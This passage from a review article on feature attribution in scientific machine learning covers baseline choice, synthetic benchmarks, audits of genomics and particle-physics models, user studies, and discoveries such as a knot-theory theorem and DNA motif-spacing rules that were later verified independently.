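| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The two methods gave almost identical maps for each baseline, so nearly all the variation comes from the baseline. The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is the nineteenth century, but not when it is zero. A scientist looking for signs of global warming would want the nineteenth-century baseline. Zero is the default in much of the software, and here it mainly shows that the tropics are well above freezing. No map in the training data was close to 0°C everywhere, so the zero-baseline explanation also relies on the network's response to an input unlike any it was trained on.

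This experiment has no planted rule, so it cannot show that any of the maps is wrong. Mamalakis and colleagues regard the variety of maps as useful because each baseline corresponds to a different scientific question. But the scientist has to choose the question and report it, and the group observed that earth scientists using attribution typically did not discuss the baseline.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods arises because the methods measure effects against different references. They trained a network on 2,000 cases generated by a known formula and found that some features' scores shifted clearly when the baseline changed from zero to the average. Ranking the scores hides this difference in references.

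### Noise features and planted suppressors

Many scientific datasets contain a few useful measurements among many irrelevant ones. *ChaosMining* (2024) imitates such data with formulas that use only the first few features of each case and ignore 100 others, which contain random noise. The standard dataset has 10,000 cases, four fifths of them for training. The benchmark covers gradients, integrated gradients, ablation and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. It scores each method by the share of the predictive features that the method places at the top of its ranking.

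Plain gradients consistently came first, although they had scored almost zero on the sea temperatures. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Separating real features from noise only requires knowing whether the prediction responds to a feature, not the sign or size of the feature's contribution to a particular case. The slope for an ignored feature should be close to zero. Methods that multiply the slope by the feature's value are probably at a disadvantage here, since an irrelevant feature can get a high score just because its value is extreme.

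The ranking was less uniform for images and sound. In the image test, the network had to recognize a small picture pasted onto a larger background of random noise or flowers. Gradients usually did best again, but ablating whole patches did better when the background was flowers and the picture was always in the centre. In the sound test, one of ten channels contained a spoken command and the rest contained noise or rainforest recordings. Integrated gradients did worst with every type of network. In the tests with formulas, all four methods did better when the network predicted better, so explanations seem to fail on noisy data partly because the network has learned less.

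*ChaosMining* also tests the methods on real data, using each to repeatedly discard the least important of 369 features describing bank customers. Selecting features by ablation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT consistently gave better predictions than selecting them with conventional statistical models. The paper does not list gradients, which did best on its synthetic data, among these methods. A single dataset of bank customers is weak evidence about scientific data, but it is a reason not to choose a method only by its ranking on synthetic data.

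Suppressor variables are harder to deal with than noise features because a good model ignores noise features but uses suppressors to cancel noise. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, put suppressor variables in images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that separates the two classes occupies the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies independently of the class, occupies the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left one, even though no pixel in the right half is related to the class.

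The group generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. Each explanation method was scored by the probability that it ranks a random informative pixel above a random uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling and LIME stayed near 0.6, and SHAP and LRP scored between that and 1. In one example, shuffling and LRP assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

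Four methods came close to 1. The simplest calculates the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output. FIRM, a related method, measures how the average output varies with a pixel. The other two, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, estimate from the training data which part of each unit's input carries the signal. All four use the data as well as the model. As a side effect, the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image closely matched their average over all images and depended little on the image itself.

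These scores compare explanations with the truth about the data, so a method that faithfully reports the classifier's use of the upper right corner loses points. PatternAttribution's score depended heavily on which truth was chosen. It ignored suppressors almost perfectly, but scored only 0.4 on the circles and squares because it gave positive credit to frames that counted against the answer. A scientist who wants to know where a signal is should therefore prefer different methods from one who wants to know what raised or lowered a particular prediction.

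### Whether the network learned the planted rule

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that a model trained on synthetic data may not learn the relationships planted in the data. It therefore builds models by hand, choosing the weights so that each model's behaviour is known exactly. Any wrong attribution score is then the fault of the attribution method. Such tests are well suited to finding defects in methods, but scientists use trained networks, and a handmade model cannot show how networks learn to use correlated measurements.

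The planted data can also contain little else that is useful for classification. The images in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) show simple shapes in front of crowded picture-book scenes, and the background does not help to identify the shape. A network that classifies well must be using the shape, so an explanation that credits the background is wrong. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show which part of a circle the network uses.

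Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the drop in the trained network's prediction when that part is missing. They extend an earlier benchmark, which used computer-drawn birds whose wings or beaks an experimenter can remove cleanly, to black-and-white images, tables and time series. In 2026, they tested nine widely used explanation methods against this standard and found significant limitations.

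The same program draws the bird with and without wings, so this design avoids the artefacts of greying out pixels. But it defines a part's true importance as the effect of removing that part alone, so it has the same problem with OR. If either the wings or the beak is enough for the network to recognize a species, both have a "true" importance of zero, and a method that gives them credit scores lower.

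For some physical systems, explanations can be checked against the known equations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from 1963 that became the standard example of chaos. Its state circles one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe comes next. Unlike the sea-temperature formula, the Lorenz equations contain products of variables, so the features interact.

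They trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead, and it accounted for 99.99% of the variance. From the equations, they calculated how strongly each variable influences each later variable at every point. They put these exact slopes into the formulas for gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients to get three references that do not depend on the network.

Except, again, for the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions, the methods agreed well with the reference built for their own type, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the sizes of the scores. Against a reference of another type, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Higgs's group concludes that the types of method measure different things and that there is no single true explanation they all approximate. The high correlations are weaker evidence of the methods' quality than they may seem,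 because each reference uses practically the same formula as the methods it is meant to test. They mostly show that the network's slopes resemble the real ones.

The explanations matched the physics best near the crossing, where forecasts were somewhat worse. Most methods matched it least on the lobes, where forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to the way errors grow. Small errors stay small on the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong slopes, but near the crossing it has to get the slopes right. The gradient gives the network's own slopes exactly, so its errors on the lobes are failures of the network to learn the physics. Forecast accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where the explanations could be trusted.

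Full-size weather models allow a rougher version of this test, because meteorologists have long calculated such slopes for conventional forecasting models. A review by Higgs and colleagues describes a 2025 comparison by Baño-Medina and colleagues for the storm Xynthia, in which an AI model and a physics-based model both traced the storm's growth to the same narrow band of moisture. But in 2026 Tian and colleagues found that the slopes of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, overstated the influence of moisture about tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts. These comparisons can show that a network's slopes are physically implausible, but they cannot establish that plausible ones are correct, because conventional weather models are approximations too.

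## Audits of working scientific models and published explanations

Audits examine the kinds of networks and explanations that scientists publish, whereas the benchmarks with planted rules tested networks trained for the purpose. In an audit the full rule is unknown, but in some fields other experiments have revealed part of it. In genomics, for example, laboratories have mapped where many proteins attach to DNA, so an auditor can check whether an explanation highlights those sites.

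### What genomics papers report

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, first surveyed how genomics papers use explanation methods. They searched abstracts in the Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, for terms from genomics, machine learning and interpretability, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract data from the full texts. For each paper, it recorded the explanation methods, any reason for choosing them, how the authors checked the explanations, how many successful examples they showed and whether they reported failures. The prompt included ten examples the team had worked out by hand, and the model checked its answers against the paper in a second pass.

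One of the three authors then checked 100 randomly chosen papers. Overall agreement with the language model was 98%, ranging from 96% for the type of check to 100% for the number of methods.

Of the surveyed papers, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge whether the explanations made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in the laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, typically without reporting how many others were examined or whether any had failed.

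The larger percentages are probably about right, although the search was broad and may have included papers that don't explain anything, because one search term, "attention mechanism", is also the name of a common network component. The 2.81% is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because a random sample of 100 papers contains only about three with laboratory tests, and the language model and the human reader disagreed about the type of check on four of them. A low figure is not necessarily a fault, since some authors only want a rough check on a predictor and others publish their laboratory work separately.

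### Five proteins, three networks and five methods

Zhou, Huang and Li ran an audit to find out how much these habits matter. They chose five transcription factors, which are proteins that bind DNA and help control which genes are active. Each recognizes a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. The task was to predict whether a factor binds to a given stretch of DNA.

The team used three foundation models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). Foundation models are large networks that are first trained on a great deal of unlabelled data and then adapted to particular tasks. The training set had about 289,000 sequences, and the 11,500 test sequences came from chromosome 9, which the team had kept out of training. NTv3 predicted best for all five factors. DNABERT-2 was right only 58.7% of the time for MAX, so there was little to explain in that case.

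The five explanation methods were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, in silico mutagenesis and the categorical Jacobian. In silico mutagenesis, a common genomics test, changes one letter of the sequence at a time. The categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position alters the letters the model predicts at other positions, and the team averaged these effects to get one score per position.

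The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.021. The team also measured the overlap between the methods' 20 highest-scoring positions, dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest overlap was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

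The two methods shared about two thirds of their top 20 positions, more than the paper implies by describing 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions between them, so they score 13/27, or about 0.48. Two random lists would have scored about 0.02. The rank correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement, because they cover all roughly 500 positions in a sequence, and methods that agree on the motif can still rank the hundreds of unimportant positions differently. But the other nine pairs of methods had less overlap in their top 20.

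Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement counts against a method only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and remove features in the same way, and if sampling error is too small to account for the disagreement. The genomics audit does not meet this standard, because integrated gradients divides up the binding prediction while the categorical Jacobian measures dependence between positions. There was little reason to expect the two to agree. Even so, a scientist who uses one method may publish a very different map from a colleague who uses another.

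The audit also compared the explanations with known binding sites from the UniBind database, which were available for more than 88,000 of the sequences. For each sequence, the team took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the real site it covered, with 1 being perfect. The table gives the results for NTv3.

| Factor | Why the team chose it | Prediction accuracy | Typical overlap |
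|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95.0% | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 88.5% | 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif, to test precision | 94.1% | 0.2–0.4, near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 |

Accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of whether the explanation would find the site. The results also show that a few good examples are weak evidence for an explanation method. If only 1% of the 1,808 SP1 sequences with known sites gave a good match by chance, an author could choose from 18 successful examples, far more than most of the surveyed papers show.

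### Conclusions that depend on masking

The audit tested faithfulness by replacing letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base, starting with those that the explanation ranked highest. If the ranking is faithful, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly. The team also ran the test in reverse, restoring letters to a fully masked sequence. For CTCF with NTv3, the prediction fell fastest when letters were masked in the order given by in silico mutagenesis. Over the whole masking process, integrated gradients did best for most factors, but no method was consistently best. For SP1 and TBP, predictions stayed high whichever of the five methods was used to rank the letters. The team interpreted this as a failure of the methods to find the features that drive those predictions.

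Masking gives a network unusual inputs, and its response to them can distort the test. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, reanalysed the audit using their own trained versions of DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA, with integrated gradients as the explanation method. They point out that the test makes sense only if the network classifies a fully masked sequence as unbound. For CTCF, such a sequence had a predicted binding probability of 0.596, which counts as bound. The average prediction began at 0.676, fell to 0.555 with 32 letters masked, and rose to 0.767 with 128 masked. Because the prediction rose as more evidence was removed, it could not measure the value of that evidence. For MAX, the fully masked prediction was only 0.032, so the test was usable.

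DNABERT-2 has an additional problem because it splits DNA into chunks of several letters, and each N that replaces a masked letter breaks up a chunk. A 512-letter sequence makes about 112 chunks before masking and 186 after 50 letters are masked. Masking therefore also changes how the network groups the remaining letters. HyenaDNA processes single letters and does not have this problem, so the results for the two networks are not comparable.

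The ranking of methods by faithfulness and the comparisons between networks both depend on the masking test. In silico mutagenesis may also have an advantage in this test because both change letters. The disagreement between methods and the poor overlap with binding sites do not depend on it. Han and Kim did not examine NTv3, so its results may be sound. Evaluating a fully masked sequence once would be a useful first check.

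The conclusion about SP1 and TBP looks doubtful. In Han and Kim's networks, masking the positions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the prediction much more than masking random positions, by 1.02 standard deviations for SP1 and 1.19 for TBP. The networks apparently used the top-ranked positions, even though these were not in the binding sites.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared methods for explaining networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most faithful method for every type of network it tested, ahead of integrated gradients, gradient × input, a method based on attention weights and a random ranking. But this comparison also relied on masking, so the methods might rank differently if genes were removed in another way.

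### When the network does not need the binding site

A network can sometimes tell bound from unbound DNA without finding the binding site. Stretches that contain SP1 or TBP sites often differ from other DNA in how frequently particular letters and short combinations of letters occur. A network that relies on these frequencies uses small pieces of evidence from the whole sequence, so the highest attribution scores need not fall on the motif. In Han and Kim's results for SP1, the highest score was at position 5, while the motif was at position 244. For CTCF, the highest score was at position 230 and the motif was at position 236.

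Zhou, Huang and Li suspected that composition was responsible, but counted the result as a failure of the explanation methods. Han and Kim argue that the explanations may be correct and that the networks do not use the motif. Their best evidence is a simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of short letter combinations. On the usual scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), its score was within 0.095 of the full network's for both SP1 and TBP, while the gap for CTCF was 0.319.

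Han and Kim had already chosen unbound sequences with the same GC content as the bound ones, and a classifier that used GC content alone did little better than guessing, so the useful differences must lie in more complicated patterns. The original audit matched its unbound sequences by chromosome and length, and its paper mentions no matching by composition. The audit was also intended to contrast SP1 sites in GC-rich DNA with TBP sites in AT-rich DNA. But in Han and Kim's data, the DNA around the two kinds of site had nearly the same GC content (58.0% for SP1 and 58.2% for TBP), even though the TBP motif itself is AT-rich.

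In another test, the TBP network gave completely random sequences an average binding probability of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real bound sequences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because completely random sequences don't resemble natural DNA. The MAX network also gave random sequences a high probability, 0.861, although the motif often appeared in its explanations.

Han and Kim's other criticism is that the audit did not compare its overlap scores with chance, although its own guidelines recommend a random baseline. A stretch of L letters placed at random in a sequence of N letters covers on average a share

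L / (N − L + 1)

of the site. With N = 512, this is 3.8% for CTCF, whose motif has 19 letters, and 2.0% for MAX, whose motif has 10. Chance overlap is higher in practice because binding sites tend to lie near the middle of the sequence. For SP1 and TBP, the measured overlaps were about 1%, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the explanations located the sites no better than a guess.

Correcting for chance did not change GATA1's rank, although Han and Kim also claim that it moved GATA1 from a failure to the second-best result, ahead of MAX. GATA1 was already second in their uncorrected scores, with 0.502 against 0.339 for MAX. GATA1's corrected score varied from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs, although accuracy hardly changed. This variation was smaller than the difference between the three factors whose sites the explanations found and the two whose sites they missed.

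Composition is useful in many other genomics tasks. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) compared classifiers that used the internal activity of foundation models with classifiers that used only the frequencies of six-letter combinations. The frequencies did better than DNABERT-2 on 44 of 57 datasets, HyenaDNA on 40 and NTv3 on only 13. Unlike the models in the audit, these had not been trained further on the tasks. The results show that a network can often classify well without learning how the letters are arranged over longer distances. Short motifs may still matter, because six letters can include much of one.

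Errors can also come from the explanation method. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* reports that gradient maps can show false signals in and around motifs. The networks represent each DNA letter as four numbers, one set to 1 and the others to 0, and the gradient can include changes to these numbers that do not correspond to any real mutation. Removing that part of the gradient generally made the motifs clearer.

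### Jet classifiers and weather models

Particle physicists have a similar partial check on their explanations. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, studied networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A jet typically has three cores if it comes from a top quark, two if it comes from a Higgs boson, and one if it comes from a light quark or gluon. The networks received simulated jets as sequences of splittings, in which one particle becomes two. Physicists know roughly which splittings distinguish the three types of jet.

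Patel and Ganguly tested three explanation methods on three networks. GNNShap calculates Shapley values for the connections between splittings, GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the jet that preserves the prediction, and GradCAM combines gradients with the network's internal activity. When applied to one of the networks, the Particle Transformer, GNNShap assigned the most importance in Higgs jets to the energetic splitting that creates the two cores, while GradCAM assigned the most to low-energy radiation at small angles. Patel and Ganguly consider both results physically meaningful and conclude that no method is best for every network.

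The study measured agreement between methods by averaging the properties of the splittings in each jet, weighted by importance, and comparing the averages. For the Particle Transformer, the correlation between GNNExplainer and GNNShap for one measure of momentum was 0.63 in Higgs jets but −0.17 in single-core jets. Even the positive correlations may overstate the agreement, because both averages describe the same jet and can be similar even when the importance weights differ. One of the highest correlations in the study, 0.91, was for an angle that should be irrelevant to the classification.

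Patel and Ganguly chose the best explanation method for each network mainly by how well its scores tracked quantities that physicists already use to classify jets. This criterion favours explanations that agree with theory, even if the network works differently. They also report that the Particle Transformer has nearly rediscovered a standard measure of two-core structure, citing a correlation of 0.65, but their table for that measure gives −0.36 for the same entry. The 0.65 appears in a different table, as the agreement between GNNExplainer and GNNShap. They seem to have mixed up the two tables, so the evidence for rediscovery is weaker than the paper suggests.

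When Patel and Ganguly removed the connections that GNNShap ranked highest, the predictions for top and Higgs jets collapsed but those for single-core jets hardly changed. They attribute the small change to the many weak emissions in a single-core jet, none of which is essential. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that GNNShap ranked the wrong connections highest for these jets. They suggest removing random connections for comparison, but leave this to later work.

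Much like Murphy and Bassett, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes attribution studies of jet classifiers for reporting which inputs matter but not how the network combines them. Audits in weather and climate science have not yet gone as far. Higgs and colleagues report that it is still unknown how much unrealistic inputs distort attributions for realistic models of the Earth system.

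### Experiments with human readers

A correct attribution is useful to a scientist only if it helps them understand something. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested a related ability, choosing the more accurate of two models, and used a placebo as a control. They showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and each worker chose between the models ten times. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings came from New York, so the New York model was the correct answer.

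Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model. The placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. In the sparse version of the data, the models used eight additional features, most of them categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
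| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

The 60.2% for random numbers probably came from participants also seeing each model's error on the example. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have given 60% correct answers on the sparse data. SHAP's advantage over random numbers was about 9 points on the sparse data and only 3 on the dense data. Without a placebo group, SHAP might have been credited with an improvement of almost 20 points over guessing on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were of marginal use. That seems slightly harsh for SHAP on the sparse data, but choosing the better of two models also requires much less than understanding how either one works.

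*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Participants who saw uninformative attribution maps did worse than those who saw no explanation.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size. A coloured overlay marked its location but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. The overlay covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 more.

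The groups shown explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% correct were right on average 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% and 55% groups did clearly worse than the 100% group, but the difference between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether poor explanations were worse than none.

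The results for perfect explanations are more worrying for scientific use. Of the 51 people who saw them, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and 14 could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Among the 23 good predictors, 11 described the wrong pattern or none. People also judged their own understanding poorly, since 37% of the group given the least accurate explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Baer and colleagues deliberately used an abstract task in which background knowledge could not help. A scientist would have such knowledge, but would usually face a much more complicated rule.

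In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts who received explanations with an AI's predictions outperformed experts who received only the predictions, by 7.7 percentage points in a factory task and 4.7 points in a medical one. They did better mainly because they became better at deciding when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), people read chest X-rays with AI advice and highlighted image regions, written explanations or both. The explanations helped when both they and the advice were correct, but a correct explanation of wrong advice made participants more likely to accept the advice.

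These experiments measured decisions, and an expert can make better decisions without learning how the features and the outcome are related. *XALIGN* (2026) comes closer to addressing whether experts learn that relationship, but it relies on the opinions of a few experts, one of whom worked with meteorological data. They tried a tool that displays attributions together with rules extracted from the model. All of them said that it showed clearly which features were important, but that interactions between features made it harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction.

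## Discoveries made with attribution and then checked

Attribution has helped researchers discover things that others can check without trusting the network. The clearest case comes from pure mathematics, where the check is a proof.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two loops are the same knot if one can bend into the shape of the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. The signature is an algebraic invariant, a whole number with close ties to four-dimensional geometry. Most knots are hyperbolic, meaning that the space around the loop has exactly one natural curved geometry, whose volume and certain lengths are geometric invariants.

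In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues from DeepMind and two universities suspected an undiscovered link between the two types of invariant. They trained a small network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots held back from training, against a baseline of 25%. A knot's signature is always even, and no prediction was off by more than 2, the gap between neighbouring values.

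To find out which measurements mattered, the group used one of the simplest attribution scores:

score of feature i = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xi|

where L is the network's error. They retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied. Three features stood out, and all three describe the boundary of a region around the knot. This boundary is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and it unrolls into a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length λ. The other loops once around the knot and is a complex number μ, because it has both a length and a direction. The three features were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network trained on these alone was as accurate as the original.

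The scores gave no formula. The group plotted the signature against the real part of μ, coloured the points by λ, and saw a nonlinear pattern. From this they arrived at a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles, and it is usually close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, so the slope is −18.6, while twice the signature is −16. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%, so the slope alone predicted the signature as well as the network did from the whole list. The effect of λ in the formula depends on μ, an interaction that three average gradients could not have shown.

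The first conjecture was that, for some constants c1 and c2, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2 · signature − slope| < c1 · volume + c2

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random knots. The group then built about 36,000 unusual knots from repeated braids to look for counterexamples, and found some.

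A knot with three strands running side by side in the same direction shows why. Adding q full twists to the strands changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows with q while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random knots presumably seldom contain such long runs of twists, so more data of the same sort might never have exposed the problem.

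Heavy twisting creates very short loops in the geometry. A quantity called the injectivity radius detects them: it is the radius of the largest ball that fits at every point outside the region around the knot without overlapping itself. It was also among the next highest-scoring features. The corrected statement, now a theorem, is that for some constant c every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2 · signature − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

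The proof has three main steps:

1. Divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra. Their number is at most a constant times volume / (injectivity radius)³.
2. Use the tetrahedra to build a surface that has the knot as its edge. The number b of independent loops on this surface has a bound of the same form, and the edge winds around the knot n times, where n is the even number nearest to the slope.
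3. Apply an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland, by which the signature of the knot equals n/2 plus the signature of a b × b matrix. The signature of a matrix cannot exceed its size, so twice the knot's signature differs from n by at most 2b.

In 2022, *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* called this perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory to date. The network supplied evidence that a relationship existed. Attribution narrowed a long list of quantities to three and pointed to a fourth that the correction needed. The researchers contributed the original suspicion, the formula, the counterexamples and the proof. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would be true even if the attribution scores had been unfaithful.

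The group's other result involved much larger inputs. In the theory of symmetry, each suitable pair of permutations has a graph and a polynomial, and a conjecture, then 40 years old, says that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial. The group trained a network on the unlabelled graphs, marked the 1% of nodes with the largest gradients, and counted the edges of each type among them. One type was more common than expected across the retrained models taken together, although the network's inputs did not include the edge types. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two parts and prove a formula that gives the polynomial from those parts. The proved formula needs the labels to choose the split. The group conjectured that any split of the right form would work, which would prove the older conjecture. They checked this on about three million graphs but did not prove it.

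### Spacing rules in DNA

In biology, experiments usually settle narrower claims. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues trained a network called BPNet to predict how four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, bind DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells (*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, 2021). BPNet takes a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters and predicts the binding signal at each letter. On chromosomes held back from training, it located the strongest signals about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total signal, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

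The group used DeepLIFT to score every letter in about 150,000 stretches of DNA. These were too many to read individually, so they summarized the scores with a program called TF-MoDISco, which cuts out the high-scoring pieces, aligns them, groups similar ones and averages the scores within each group. The averages show which letters contributed to the prediction, whereas a conventional motif shows only which letters are common.

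Of the 51 patterns the program found, 18 were unusually long, and most of those came from retrotransposons, DNA sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. Counting letters in these copies gives one long, nearly identical sequence, whereas the averaged scores picked out the short part that mattered for binding.

Around the Nanog motif, the average attribution scores rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, roughly one turn of the DNA double helix. The group placed pairs of motifs in random sequences at different distances and recorded the predicted binding. Predicted Nanog binding varied with the same period as a second Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif moved further away. A Sox2 motif also strengthened predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif did not strengthen predicted Sox2 binding. These experiments on the network turned a pattern in the scores into a rule about pairs of motifs.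 Random sequences are unusual inputs, but disrupting motifs in real sequences gave similar, smaller effects.

The distances between motifs in the mouse genome follow the same period, as does the measured Nanog signal. This is good evidence, though the network helped locate the motifs. *MEPP*, which describes a separate statistical method for relating motif positions to binding strength, also reports a spacing of about 10 letters for Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs.

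In the laboratory, Avsec's group used CRISPR gene editing on one region containing both motifs, changing two letters in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif. The results matched the network's predictions. Damaging the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from its site and also weakened Nanog binding across the region. Damaging the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding at the motif and nearby but left Sox2 binding unchanged.

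These edits confirm that Sox2 helps Nanog and not the reverse, at least in this region. They test the spacing rule less directly, because they destroyed motifs without moving them. A more direct test would be to insert five letters between two motifs, which would put them on opposite sides of the helix and should reduce binding if the rule holds. The cause of the periodicity is also unknown. Proteins on the same side of the DNA may touch each other (biologists already knew that Sox2 and Nanog interact), or Nanog may prefer the exposed side of DNA wound around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packages it.

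### An artefact and some weak motifs

BPNet's successor, ChromBPNet, predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. Laboratories measure accessibility with enzymes that cut DNA where it is exposed. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025, *ChromBPNet*) trained an early version and computed attribution scores for its predictions. The scores for the total signal highlighted familiar motifs, but many of the letters highlighted for the exact cut positions matched the cutting enzyme's sequence preference rather than any known protein motif.

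The scores had correctly shown that the network was modelling the measuring instrument. The group recognized the pattern because other researchers had already described the enzyme's preference. They trained a smaller network on background DNA, where the enzyme is the main influence on the positions, and then trained the main network to learn only what the smaller one could not explain.

In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used the corrected model to look for weak motifs, which are hard to tell apart from chance matches in conventional searches. One candidate differed from the ideal sequence at 5 of its 15 letters. Changing two of the candidate's letters in living cells significantly reduced chromatin accessibility around it.

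They also edited a stronger motif next to it, alone and together with the weak one. This gave them all four combinations of the two features, as in the table for OR and AND. Together, the two motifs opened the DNA more than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction the model predicted also exists in the cell.

In another region, two Sox2 motifs had identical sequences, but the model predicted that removing the one closer to other motifs would have the larger effect. Damaging the closer motif reduced accessibility more than threefold, while damaging the other reduced it only slightly. A list of important motifs could not have distinguished the two. In both regions, the measured effects differed slightly in size from the predictions.

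### Reducing drag in a turbulent flow

The evidence from fluid dynamics is more recent and less direct. Turbulence near a wall increases drag on the fluid flowing along it. Earlier work had trained a network to forecast the fluid's velocity and used SHAP to mark the places that mattered most to the forecast. In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025) asked whether suppressing turbulence in those places would reduce drag.

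Controllers that blow or suck fluid through the wall were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each version was rewarded for reducing a different target. Two of the targets, bursts and streaks, come from the traditional theory of turbulence. Bursts carry fluid towards or away from the wall, and streaks are long bands of fast or slow fluid. The table gives averages over 150 starting conditions. Net saving subtracts the energy the controller uses.

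| Target of the controller | Drag reduction | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 33.7% | 30.6% |
| Drag itself | 31.9% | 25.9% |
| Bursts | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| Streaks | 20.9% | 18.0% |

The SHAP-based controller also did best in two flows that none of the controllers had trained on. All of these tests were simulations, not laboratory experiments, but the simulations solve the equations of fluid motion, so they don't depend on the forecasting network.

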